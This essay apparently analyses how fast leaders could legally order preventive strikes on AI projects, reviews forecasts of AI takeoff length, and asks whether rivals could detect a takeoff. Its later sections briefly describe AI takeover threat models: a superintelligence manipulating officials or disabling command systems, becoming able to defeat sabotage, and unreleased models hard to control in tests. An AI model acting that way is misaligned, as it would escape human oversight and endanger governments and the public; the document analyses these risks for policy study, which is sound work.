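The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress last declared war in 1942, but presidents have ordered many attacks since. In 1973 Congress tried to regain some control by passing the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. Anderson (2026) explains the resolution's two deadlines in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must then withdraw them within 60 days of the report unless Congress has authorised the operation. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to leave safely.

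Both deadlines fall after the forces have gone in. The resolution requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but not to get its approval. It also states that the president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a law that specifically authorizes it, or after an attack on the United States or its forces. Read strictly, this would rule out any preventive strike that Congress had not approved, but presidents have treated the passage as a statement of opinion.

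They rely instead on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) sets out the office's two-part test. A president may use force without Congress's approval if he can reasonably conclude that it serves important national interests, and if the operation will not be extensive enough in "nature, scope, and duration" to count as a war. The office defines war as long and substantial fighting that puts American troops at significant risk. It bases this view largely on history, arguing that presidents have often used force without approval and that Congress has tolerated it.

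The second part of the test requires a forecast of how the enemy will respond. A raid on a single building passes easily if the enemy does not hit back, but might fail if it starts a long war. China has nuclear weapons, so a strike on a data centre there should be among the clearest cases for asking Congress first. But the president makes the forecast himself. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the office's memo set out the legal arguments and left the constitutional judgement to Trump, according to Just Security, an online law journal. The office has also sometimes suggested that the limits might not apply when a president acts in national self-defence, and a president frightened by a rival's superintelligence would surely claim to be doing so.

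Lawyers disagree about how much of this is law. A former member of the office writes in Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* that he does not know whether it was, because the Constitution gives no clear answer. Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* concludes that "there are only political constraints" on a president who wants to strike.

The rules are looser still for the covert sabotage near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder. A president must approve a covert operation in a written finding, but if there is no time to write it first, he has 48 hours to do so afterwards. He must also inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in exceptional cases only eight senior members, and none of them can veto the operation.

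### June 2025 and February 2026

Before the US bombed Fordow in June 2025, the administration told Republican leaders in Congress about the strike, but not leading Democrats. Hegseth said the administration formally notified Congress once the aircraft were safely away. Trump sent his written report on 23 June, two days after the strike, citing his powers as commander in chief, important national interests and the collective self-defence of Israel. Just Security called the justifications unconvincing. On 27 June the Senate voted 53 to 47 to reject a resolution against further hostilities, but by then Iran and Israel had stopped fighting.

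Members of Congress had more warning in 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed senior members of both parties in the last week of February, before Trump gave the order, but the administration did not ask for a vote. On 2 March, two days after the attack began, Trump reported it to Congress in a letter. He wrote that he was doing so "as part of my efforts to keep Congress fully informed" (ABC News, 2026). The government gave its fullest legal explanation almost two months into the war, in a State Department memo described in Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026). It said that it had acted partly at Israel's request and in Israel's defence.

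The 2025 raid fits the Justice Department's test fairly well, since it was over in one night and no Americans died, but the 2026 war does not, because Caine warned Trump beforehand that a large campaign could kill many Americans. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, argued that the war was "unconstitutional from the start" because it was not a response to an imminent attack and Congress had not approved it. But the weaker legal case did not delay the war beyond the weeks Trump spent moving forces and negotiating.

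### What happened when the 60 days ran out

Trump's report of 2 March set the deadline for withdrawal at 1 May. On that day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since the ceasefire of 7 April.

This was hard to believe, because the US Navy had been blockading Iran's ports since 13 April and had disabled an Iranian ship on 19 April by firing on its engine. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* points out that a blockade is an act of war, and that Trump told an audience in Florida on 1 May, "We're in a war". Anderson adds that the law also covers imminent fighting, and Trump was threatening to resume the attack at any moment.

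Earlier presidents had used similar arguments, though on a smaller scale. Ronald Reagan treated clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as a series of separate incidents, each with its own 60-day limit. Barack Obama argued in 2011 that the bombing of Libya no longer amounted to "hostilities", although the Office of Legal Counsel disagreed.

The United States resumed its strikes on Iran on 7 July, and Trump reported them in a letter dated 10 July. According to *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran* (O'Brien, Shane and Satter, 2026), his administration held that this gave it another 60 days to fight. If that is right, a president can fight for up to 60 days, pause, and start again. The second period ended in early September, and limited strikes continued that month.

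Congress voted repeatedly on whether to stop the war. The Senate alone had done so 15 times by 19 November, according to a senator's office quoted in IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026). The table shows the main votes. The March results come from Bomboy's *Does the War Powers Resolution debate take on a new context* (2026) and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War*. Those of 19 May and 3 June come from Anderson, those of July from NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*, and the rest from IANS.

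| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For ending the war | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47 | 53 | Fails |
| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 | Fails |
| 19 May | Senate | 50 | 47 | Moves a resolution out of committee |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 | Passes |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 | Adopts the House's resolution of 3 June |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | Passes a second resolution |
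| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 | Fails |
| 15 September | House | 220 | 204 | Passes a third resolution |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Fails |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | Rejects the House's resolution of 15 September |

The measure the Senate adopted on 23 June was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president to sign or veto. According to Anderson, it was the first concurrent resolution ordering a withdrawal under the War Powers Resolution to pass both chambers. Trump refused to comply, and most lawyers think he did not have to. The War Powers Resolution provides for withdrawal by concurrent resolution, but in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in another law. A joint resolution would have legal force, but the president can veto it, as Trump did with resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. Congress then needs two-thirds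 of each chamber to override him. Just Security calls this an inversion of the Constitution because Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to stop a war, when a simple majority was supposed to be required to start one.

Anderson thinks the votes still matter. The Justice Department's case for presidential power depends on Congress having accepted that power, and a resolution against a war is good evidence that Congress has not. It might also make judges, who usually refuse to rule on such disputes, more willing to hear one. Anderson also argues that presidents adjust the pace and scale of a war to appear to comply with the 60-day limit. The first phase of the Iran war ended after 38 days, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz gave Trump a stronger reason to seek a ceasefire than the law did.

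Congress has more power over money. In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Two Democratic representatives then said they would oppose any funding bill that did not prohibit spending on offensive operations in Iran. A long war needs new money, but a raid uses bombs and fuel that the government has already bought. Even if Congress, the courts and the 60-day limit worked as their supporters hope, they would take effect after a first strike on a data centre had succeeded or failed.

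### Israel's vote of ministers

Under section 40 of Israel's Basic Law: The Government, the state may start a war only if the full cabinet has decided to. The prime minister must inform the Knesset, Israel's parliament, as soon as possible, but does not need its consent. The law also allows military action needed to defend the state without such a cabinet decision. Israel could therefore treat a limited raid, such as the one on al-Kibar in 2007, as something less than starting a war.

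On 30 April 2018 the Knesset voted by 62 to 41 to let the smaller security cabinet, rather than the full cabinet, decide to go to war. Supporters argued that the full cabinet had become too large to discuss a war quickly and in secret. The same amendment allowed the prime minister to go to war with only the defence minister's agreement in "extreme circumstances". Critics objected that this gave two people too much power, and the Knesset removed that provision in July. The security cabinet kept its new role, and the rule now also covers major operations that are almost certain to lead to war.

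Israel's security cabinet met on the evening of 12 June 2025 and unanimously approved the attack on Iran. The attack was ready to begin that night, so the vote delayed it by at most part of an evening. In 2007 the security cabinet had also voted only hours before the aircraft struck.

An Israeli prime minister needs his ministers' votes for a strike, so the cabinet meeting is a formality only if he already has them. Dissent in the cabinet helped delay the Osirak raid in 1981, and two senior ministers backed away from an attack on Iran in 2011. An American president can overrule his cabinet or dismiss its members, while an Israeli prime minister usually leads a coalition and may lose office if he dismisses a partner. This makes Israel's rule a more serious obstacle to a first strike than the American one, even though it involves fewer people and no vote in parliament.

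### Syria in 2013

The best example of a legislature stopping a strike concerns a planned attack on Syria in 2013. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Within days, the United States, Britain and France began preparing to bomb Syrian military targets to punish Syria for using chemical weapons and discourage it from using them again.

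David Cameron, the British prime minister, called members of Parliament back from their summer holiday. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272, with 30 members of his own Conservative Party voting against him. The motion would have approved force only in principle, and it promised another vote before British forces took part. Cameron said at once that he would respect the result.

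No law obliged him to ask, because British governments can send forces into action under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers inherited from the monarch. Tony Blair had given the Commons a vote before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and by 2011 the government's manual acknowledged a convention that members should have a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In April 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May joined American and French strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first, and members debated them two days later.

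Obama was ready to strike when Cameron lost. On 31 August he announced that he had decided to attack but would first seek a vote in Congress, adding that he believed he could act without one. He was able to wait because his generals had told him that the strike would work as well in a month as it would the next day. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the use of force on 4 September by ten votes to seven, but many members of both parties were opposed, and Obama looked likely to lose in the House. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. On 10 September Obama asked Congress to postpone its votes. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy the weapons, and neither chamber voted on the strike.

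The strike had therefore been delayed by ten days when Obama asked for the postponement, and it never took place. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Congress. Obama had doubts about the attack and might have welcomed Russia's offer anyway, but if he had not gone to Congress, the strike would probably have happened before Russia made the offer. In April 2017, Trump bombed a Syrian airbase within three days of another sarin attack in Syria, without asking Congress.

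The British vote was also quick. Cameron recalled Parliament on 27 August, and it voted two days later. For a leader in a hurry, the delay matters less than the risk that the legislature will refuse or that a public debate will warn the target. Syria had almost two weeks to move aircraft and troops before the agreement.

### What is known about China

China's constitution gives the National People's Congress, its legislature, the power to decide on war and peace. The full congress normally meets once a year. Between sessions its Standing Committee can declare a state of war, but only if someone attacks China or a treaty obliges it to help defend another country. A preventive strike on an American data centre would meet neither condition, so under the constitution China would have to wait for the annual meeting or call a special session.

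Few people expect that to happen. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, and its chairman, Xi Jinping, also leads the Communist Party and the state. By law the chairman has overall responsibility for the commission's work. China invaded Vietnam in February 1979 after Deng Xiaoping and other party leaders decided to attack. It did not declare war, and called the operation a counter-attack in self-defence. A government that can label its own attack self-defence can avoid the constitutional rules on declaring war.

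In 2020 China revised its National Defence Law to add threats to the country's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilising for war. Being shut out of advanced AI might count as such a threat. But mobilising a country is different from ordering a single strike, and no public law specifies who must approve a limited missile attack or an act of cyber sabotage. Xi might consult the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small top leadership group, or only a few generals. He has removed several members of the Central Military Commission since 2023, which has probably left fewer people willing to argue with him. Outsiders can't tell how long such consultations would take, but there is no sign that legal procedure would add any time.

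### How many days the law has added

Getting legal approval added no days before the two American attacks on Iran, and a few hours before Israel's attack in 2025. Obama's request to Congress added ten days to the plan to strike Syria in 2013 and then helped to end it. Cameron's vote in Parliament ended Britain's part in that plan after two days. An estimate of how long the United States would need before a first strike on an AI project should therefore allow no time for congressional approval, unless the president decides to involve Congress.

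Of these leaders, only Netanyahu was required to hold a vote, and only ministers took part in it. Obama and Cameron chose to ask their legislatures, though both were under political pressure to do so. A leader is most likely to make that choice when he has doubts, wants others to share the blame and believes he can wait. During a short takeoff, he would have less reason to think waiting was safe. He might still use a vote to avoid attacking, in which case his reluctance would be the cause of the delay.

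Leaders can also obtain approval early. President George W. Bush sent Congress a draft resolution on Iraq on 19 September 2002. The House approved the use of force by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October, and the Senate by 77 to 23 the next day. The invasion, the largest preventive war of recent decades, began more than five months later, so the three-week debate did not delay it. Congress could do the same for AI by debating, before any takeoff, what would justify force. It could also pass a law forbidding such an attack without its consent. The Justice Department concedes that a president has the power to act alone "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it", so a ban already in force would probably delay a first strike more than anything in the War Powers Resolution.

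## How long an AI takeoff might last

Published forecasts of an AI takeoff range from a few months to well over three years. No takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters build models from measurements of today's AI and fill the gaps with guesses. The most important guess is whether each doubling of AI's ability would take more or less time than the one before.

### How the AI Futures Model estimates a takeoff

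The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions, starting with the automation of coding. For the December 2025 version, the AI Futures Project began with data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the trend in the length of programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need for them. The forecasters extended this trend, adjusted for the help AI already gives researchers, and guessed the length of task that an Automated Coder (AC) would have to complete. These steps determine when the takeoff begins but have less effect on how long it lasts.

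Next, AI has to develop the research taste that turns an AC into a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This stage is short if AI chooses experiments nearly as well as people do by the time it masters coding.

After that, AI does all the research, and its improving taste competes with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The forecasters summarise the result in a ratio, b, which is the length of each doubling of AI's contribution to research divided by the length of the doubling before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

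T(1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹) months.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If b is 0.7, five doublings take just over eight months. An endless series would take ten months, although progress would eventually reach the limits of what any intelligence can do. If b is 1.2, five doublings take about 22 months.

Under forecaster Eli Lifland's assumptions, the median value of b is 1.2, so progress from better taste alone would gradually slow. But b is below one in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% it is about 0.7 or lower, 0.7 being the value in the group's older and more aggressive model. In the full simulations, the company also gets more chips and better code over time, so takeoffs are faster than b alone implies.

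No experiment can yet measure b directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusts the model's estimate of how long a takeoff would last less than its estimate of when one would start. He thinks disagreements about how to model a takeoff currently matter more than evidence about any single number in the model.

### The forecasts of December 2025 and August 2026

With Lifland's assumptions, the model in December 2025 gave a 26% chance that AI would go from AC to superintelligence (ASI) in under a year and a 43% chance that it would take under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up the design and production of chips, or the economy as a whole. These changes would take longer than software improvements, but Lifland thought they might make a substantial difference within a year. Companies with a lot of AI labour might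 also turn to research that needs fewer chips.

Lifland's median was therefore between one and three years, and he gave a 40% chance to more than three years. That is slower than in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half. They later raised the figure to 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months. Both estimates assume that the pace measured before the takeoff would hold during it, which it may not.

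In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time a company needs to retrain its AI to the takeoff model. A company has to train a new AI to benefit from a better algorithm. If each training run takes two months, three generations of AI need at least six months, even if the research between them takes no time. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

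Brendan Halstead worried that there might be other delays of this kind that nobody had thought of, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave each simulation a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum takeoff length. The minimum applies to the time from AC to *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead also limited the longest takeoffs, since automated chip research would make anything over five years quite unlikely. Each simulation had an equal chance of a limit of two years, five years, ten years or none. Halstead chose these round numbers by judgement, but they indicate where Halstead thinks the model is weakest.

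Other evidence in the same update suggested a faster takeoff. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. If AI acquires research taste at about the same time as it masters coding, the time between AC and SAR could shrink to almost nothing.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The forecasts changed most in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff studied internal test scores, employee surveys, and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively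 attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the test scores, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models.

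A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger speed-up in the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Her argument starts from the fact that AI improves through both more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before and overall progress still doubles, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

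progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments),

and labour must have increased by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so it takes still more labour to keep going. Cotra ends up at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also makes the very shortest takeoffs less likely, because with a fixed number of chips, progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed. Making researchers a hundred times faster would improve methods only ten times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A takeoff of a few weeks would need AI that not only works faster but also gets far more out of each experiment.

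### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

All the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Several simpler methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste put a SAR in July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its work done by AI put it in late 2027. The latest date from these methods, mid-2028, was based on how much faster employees say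 AI makes them.

These forecasts are mostly about when a SAR will arrive, but the update also implies how soon TED-AI might follow. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If the SAR also arrives in 2027, as they expect, the two would be less than 12 months apart. They therefore think there is a substantial chance that AI will take less than a year to go from replacing a company's researchers to matching top experts in nearly every field. Superintelligence would come later.

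The December model gives another reason to expect a short takeoff if it starts soon. In its simulations, the assumptions that bring automated coding forward also tend to make later progress faster. Kokotajlo was not sure this was right. A late takeoff might also be very fast, because companies would by then have far more chips for the AI to use.

The group could not settle on why its model had been wrong, which is one reason for caution. When it kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, only three months away. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should shorten but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

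### Davidson and Houlden's software explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden examine how long a takeoff might last if AI improves itself faster and faster without needing more chips, which they call a *software intelligence explosion*. They look mainly at how much less computing power AI has needed each year to reach the same performance, whereas the AI Futures Model relies on estimates of research taste.

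Their method depends on a quantity called r, the number of times that software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it. In the simplest version, in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, r determines the ratio b used above:

b = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and if r is 0.8, about 19% longer. The plausible values of r therefore allow either an explosion or a speed-up that fades.

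Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. How long a takeoff would last also depends on how many years of progress separate a SAR from superintelligence, which is unclear. A takeoff of under a year is more likely than not if the gap is three years of progress, but fairly unlikely if it is ten.

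A simpler model by Davidson is more alarming. According to Lifland and colleagues, it predicts that AI will go from its current level to superintelligence in about a year if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Project prefers its own method because it expects better choices of experiment to drive most of an explosion, and because the method can include growth in a company's supply of chips. But both methods compare how fast AI improves with how fast ideas get harder to find, and both extrapolate from a period when people did most of the research. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker support than if they were independent.

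### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gives such an explosion a more than 50% chance and expects superintelligence in 2027.

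Their views are closer than those dates suggest, and they agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. Erdil's forecast also covers only when full automation arrives, not how fast AI would improve afterwards. If some of the work still requires people until 2040, AI might become very powerful over more than a decade, with no short burst of progress for a rival to interrupt. But a takeoff could also start late and be over quickly.

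Evidence from Google DeepMind gives the slower view some support. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Writing code may not have been what limited its research. The following month, however, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The statements are hard to reconcile, so the October report is weak evidence that Anthropic is an exception.

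Thomas Kwa of METR built a deliberately cautious model in February 2026, with eight adjustable numbers instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* assumes that AI never automates quite all of the research and that people remain the bottleneck on the rest. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, the work as a whole goes

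1/(1 − f)

times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as high, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as high. Each further gain thus depends on automating the few tasks that people still do. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of the tasks in January 2026, so the path to 99% takes more than six years in the median case.

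The model does not treat research taste as a separate factor, and it assumes from the start that there will be no runaway explosion. Kwa therefore treats it as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of the takeoff after that. Research output in the model still grows at least 300-fold by 2035, so a rival could face an enormous change in a few years even without an explosion.

Kwa's assumptions may already be out of date. Cotra infers a tenfold speed-up for Anthropic, which in this formula would mean that AI was doing 90% of the work by the autumn of 2026. Kwa also guesses that researchers with unlimited computing power would need days to weeks to reach superintelligence. This is a rough lower bound on the length of a takeoff, because real companies have a limited number of chips and should take longer.

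### From superintelligence to a decisive advantage

A country with a superintelligent AI in a data centre does not yet have a decisive strategic advantage. The AI could give very good advice and write very good software, but the country would still need forces or weapons that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival.

The delays Mazarr expects in testing and manufacturing would also apply to new weapons. Even the urgently needed fuze for the Fordow bomb took two years to reach a realistic test. Superintelligence might remove much of that delay by catching mistakes in simulation and running many projects at once. But it could not rehearse an attack on all of a rival's missile submarines, and leaders would want to be very sure that none would survive to retaliate.

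Chips are another constraint, because the same data centres would have to run the AI, train its successors and serve the armed forces. At first, the country might have far less superintelligent labour than it wanted. Its leaders would also have to decide whether they trusted the AI enough to give it control of weapons, or to rely on its plans for the country's survival. Rushing that decision could be more dangerous than losing some of the country's lead.

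Theft could remove the lead altogether. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, warns in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion unless AI companies secure their models and research secrets. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself. A rival with a stolen copy would still need chips to run it, but its opponent would no longer have a monopoly.

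Superintelligence might also gain power without much manufacturing, by disabling a rival's command systems through cyberattacks or manipulating the people who run them. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Overthrowing a government from inside the country is different from disarming a foreign nuclear power, but his estimate suggests that the gap could be short if the AI did not have to build an army first.

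Mowshowitz distinguishes between the arrival of a capable AI, its effects on the physical world, the "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. Most takeoff forecasts estimate only the first. The point of no return is a better approximation of the deadline for a preventive strike, so C can be longer or shorter than the takeoff. If a takeoff lasted six months and a decisive advantage took another year, a rival might have up to 18 months to act. But it would have less than six months if, before reaching superintelligence, the AI became able to defeat sabotage or the developer copied it to hidden sites.

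### The range of forecasts

The intervals below have different starting points.

| Length | What it covers | Who considers it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | SAR to ASI | Almost none of these forecasters as a main expectation; Kwa's guess of days to weeks assumes unlimited chips |
| Several months | SAR to ASI | The AI Futures Project, in its fastest simulations, and Kokotajlo, who expects ASI in 2027 |
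| Under a year | AC to ASI | Lifland, who gave it 30% in December 2025 |
| About a year | Late 2026 to ASI | Cotra, as a naive extrapolation, and Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion |
| One to three years | AC to ASI | Lifland, who gave it another 30% |
| More than three years | AC to ASI | Lifland, who gave it the remaining 40%, including cases in which ASI never arrives |
| Six years or more | Partial to 99% automation of AI research | Kwa, before METR's study of Anthropic; Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation would make it longer still |

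## What a rival government could see, and what it could plan against

Forecasters measure a takeoff from milestones inside an AI company, such as the day its AI can replace its researchers. A foreign government would first have to learn that the company had reached one. Israel took about six years to recognise Syria's reactor, although satellites could photograph the building. The nuclear cases are a good guide to AI only if a government would get enough warning and could keep a plan ready against an AI project, as the United States did against Fordow.

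### Whether China would notice an American takeoff

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives arguments on both sides of whether China would notice a takeoff in time if the United States were ahead. Delaney expects that it would, partly because China has strong reasons to follow American AI closely and has skilled spies, whom American companies probably cannot keep out. The early stages, when AI gradually takes over research, should be the easiest to detect.

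Many influential people in China doubt that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China may be working on other approaches when an American company uses these models to build it. Spies can also report what a model does now, but it is harder to predict what the model will make possible. China could therefore have accurate information about American AI and still not see why it was dangerous.

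Prediction seems the more serious problem, because better spying would not solve it. Photographs from inside the Syrian reactor were enough to convince Prime Minister Olmert. Files stolen from an AI company might contain test scores and research plans, but officials would still have to infer the danger from those.

China could also see a threat where none exists. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way might mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance.

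Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at about 70%. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The first number covers both noticing the danger and believing it is real. Even if China were certain to do both, the result would rise only to 36%. By these estimates, better warning would help, but most of the doubt is about what the two governments would do after being warned.

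### What outsiders knew in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the leading American AI companies, had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard to control in tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

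If the companies did that, foreign governments would lose their easiest source of information, which is testing public models that anyone can pay to use. Those tests are also becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

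But the Axios report also supports the view that China would notice. If a reporter could find two dozen people to talk to, a foreign intelligence service could probably find one. The unreleased models also had visible effects. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and Mills attributes several security incidents to other unreleased models. China could therefore have known by November that American companies had much stronger models than they were selling, though it would have had more trouble learning how close those models were to superintelligence.

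METR investigated Anthropic's faster progress with better access to the company than most spies could hope for. Even so, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain which was right. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival government that read the public version would get METR's main conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Stealing the full version would give it that evidence, but it would face the same uncertainty.

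Published assessments also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, and crossing an early warning threshold does not mean that a takeoff has begun. But if a six-month takeoff had begun on 15 July, a government relying on published assessments would have learned of the danger with ten weeks left, and would have had to decide whether to attack based on a finding that the models had only plausibly crossed the threshold.

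Spies could shorten the delay, but agencies might disagree about what they had found, as two in Israel did for four months over al-Kibar. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want American companies to stop short of the strongest possible security, so that rivals can see what the companies are doing and rely on cyberattacks rather than missiles. But weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

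### Why AI has no fuelling date

Israel's deadline for striking Osirak and al-Kibar depended on a physical event, the start-up of each reactor. Israel knew this, although it did not know the exact dates.

An AI project has no such event. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its computers are answering customers' questions or running thousands of AI researchers. The window for a strike closes when the AI can help its owner defeat an attack, or when there are copies of it that the attacker cannot reach, and neither change has to be visible from outside.

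*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is "neither discrete nor observable".

Without a visible event, a government has to treat the closing date as a range of possible dates. Suppose it thinks the window is equally likely to close at any time in the next 12 months. The chance that a strike after t months comes in time is then

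1 − t/12.

Waiting three months for better intelligence carries a one-in-four chance of being too late, and waiting six months a one-in-two chance. In 2007 Ehud Barak could spend the summer improving Israel's plan at little risk, as long as his intelligence officers could tell him that the reactor was not about to start. During a takeoff, every week of waiting would carry some risk, and a rival government would have no clear way to tell which week was its last chance to strike.

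This could lead a frightened leader to attack on poor evidence, because waiting might be fatal, or a doubtful leader to keep waiting, because nothing would force a decision. A government might also start a war without realizing that it was too late for a strike to achieve anything.

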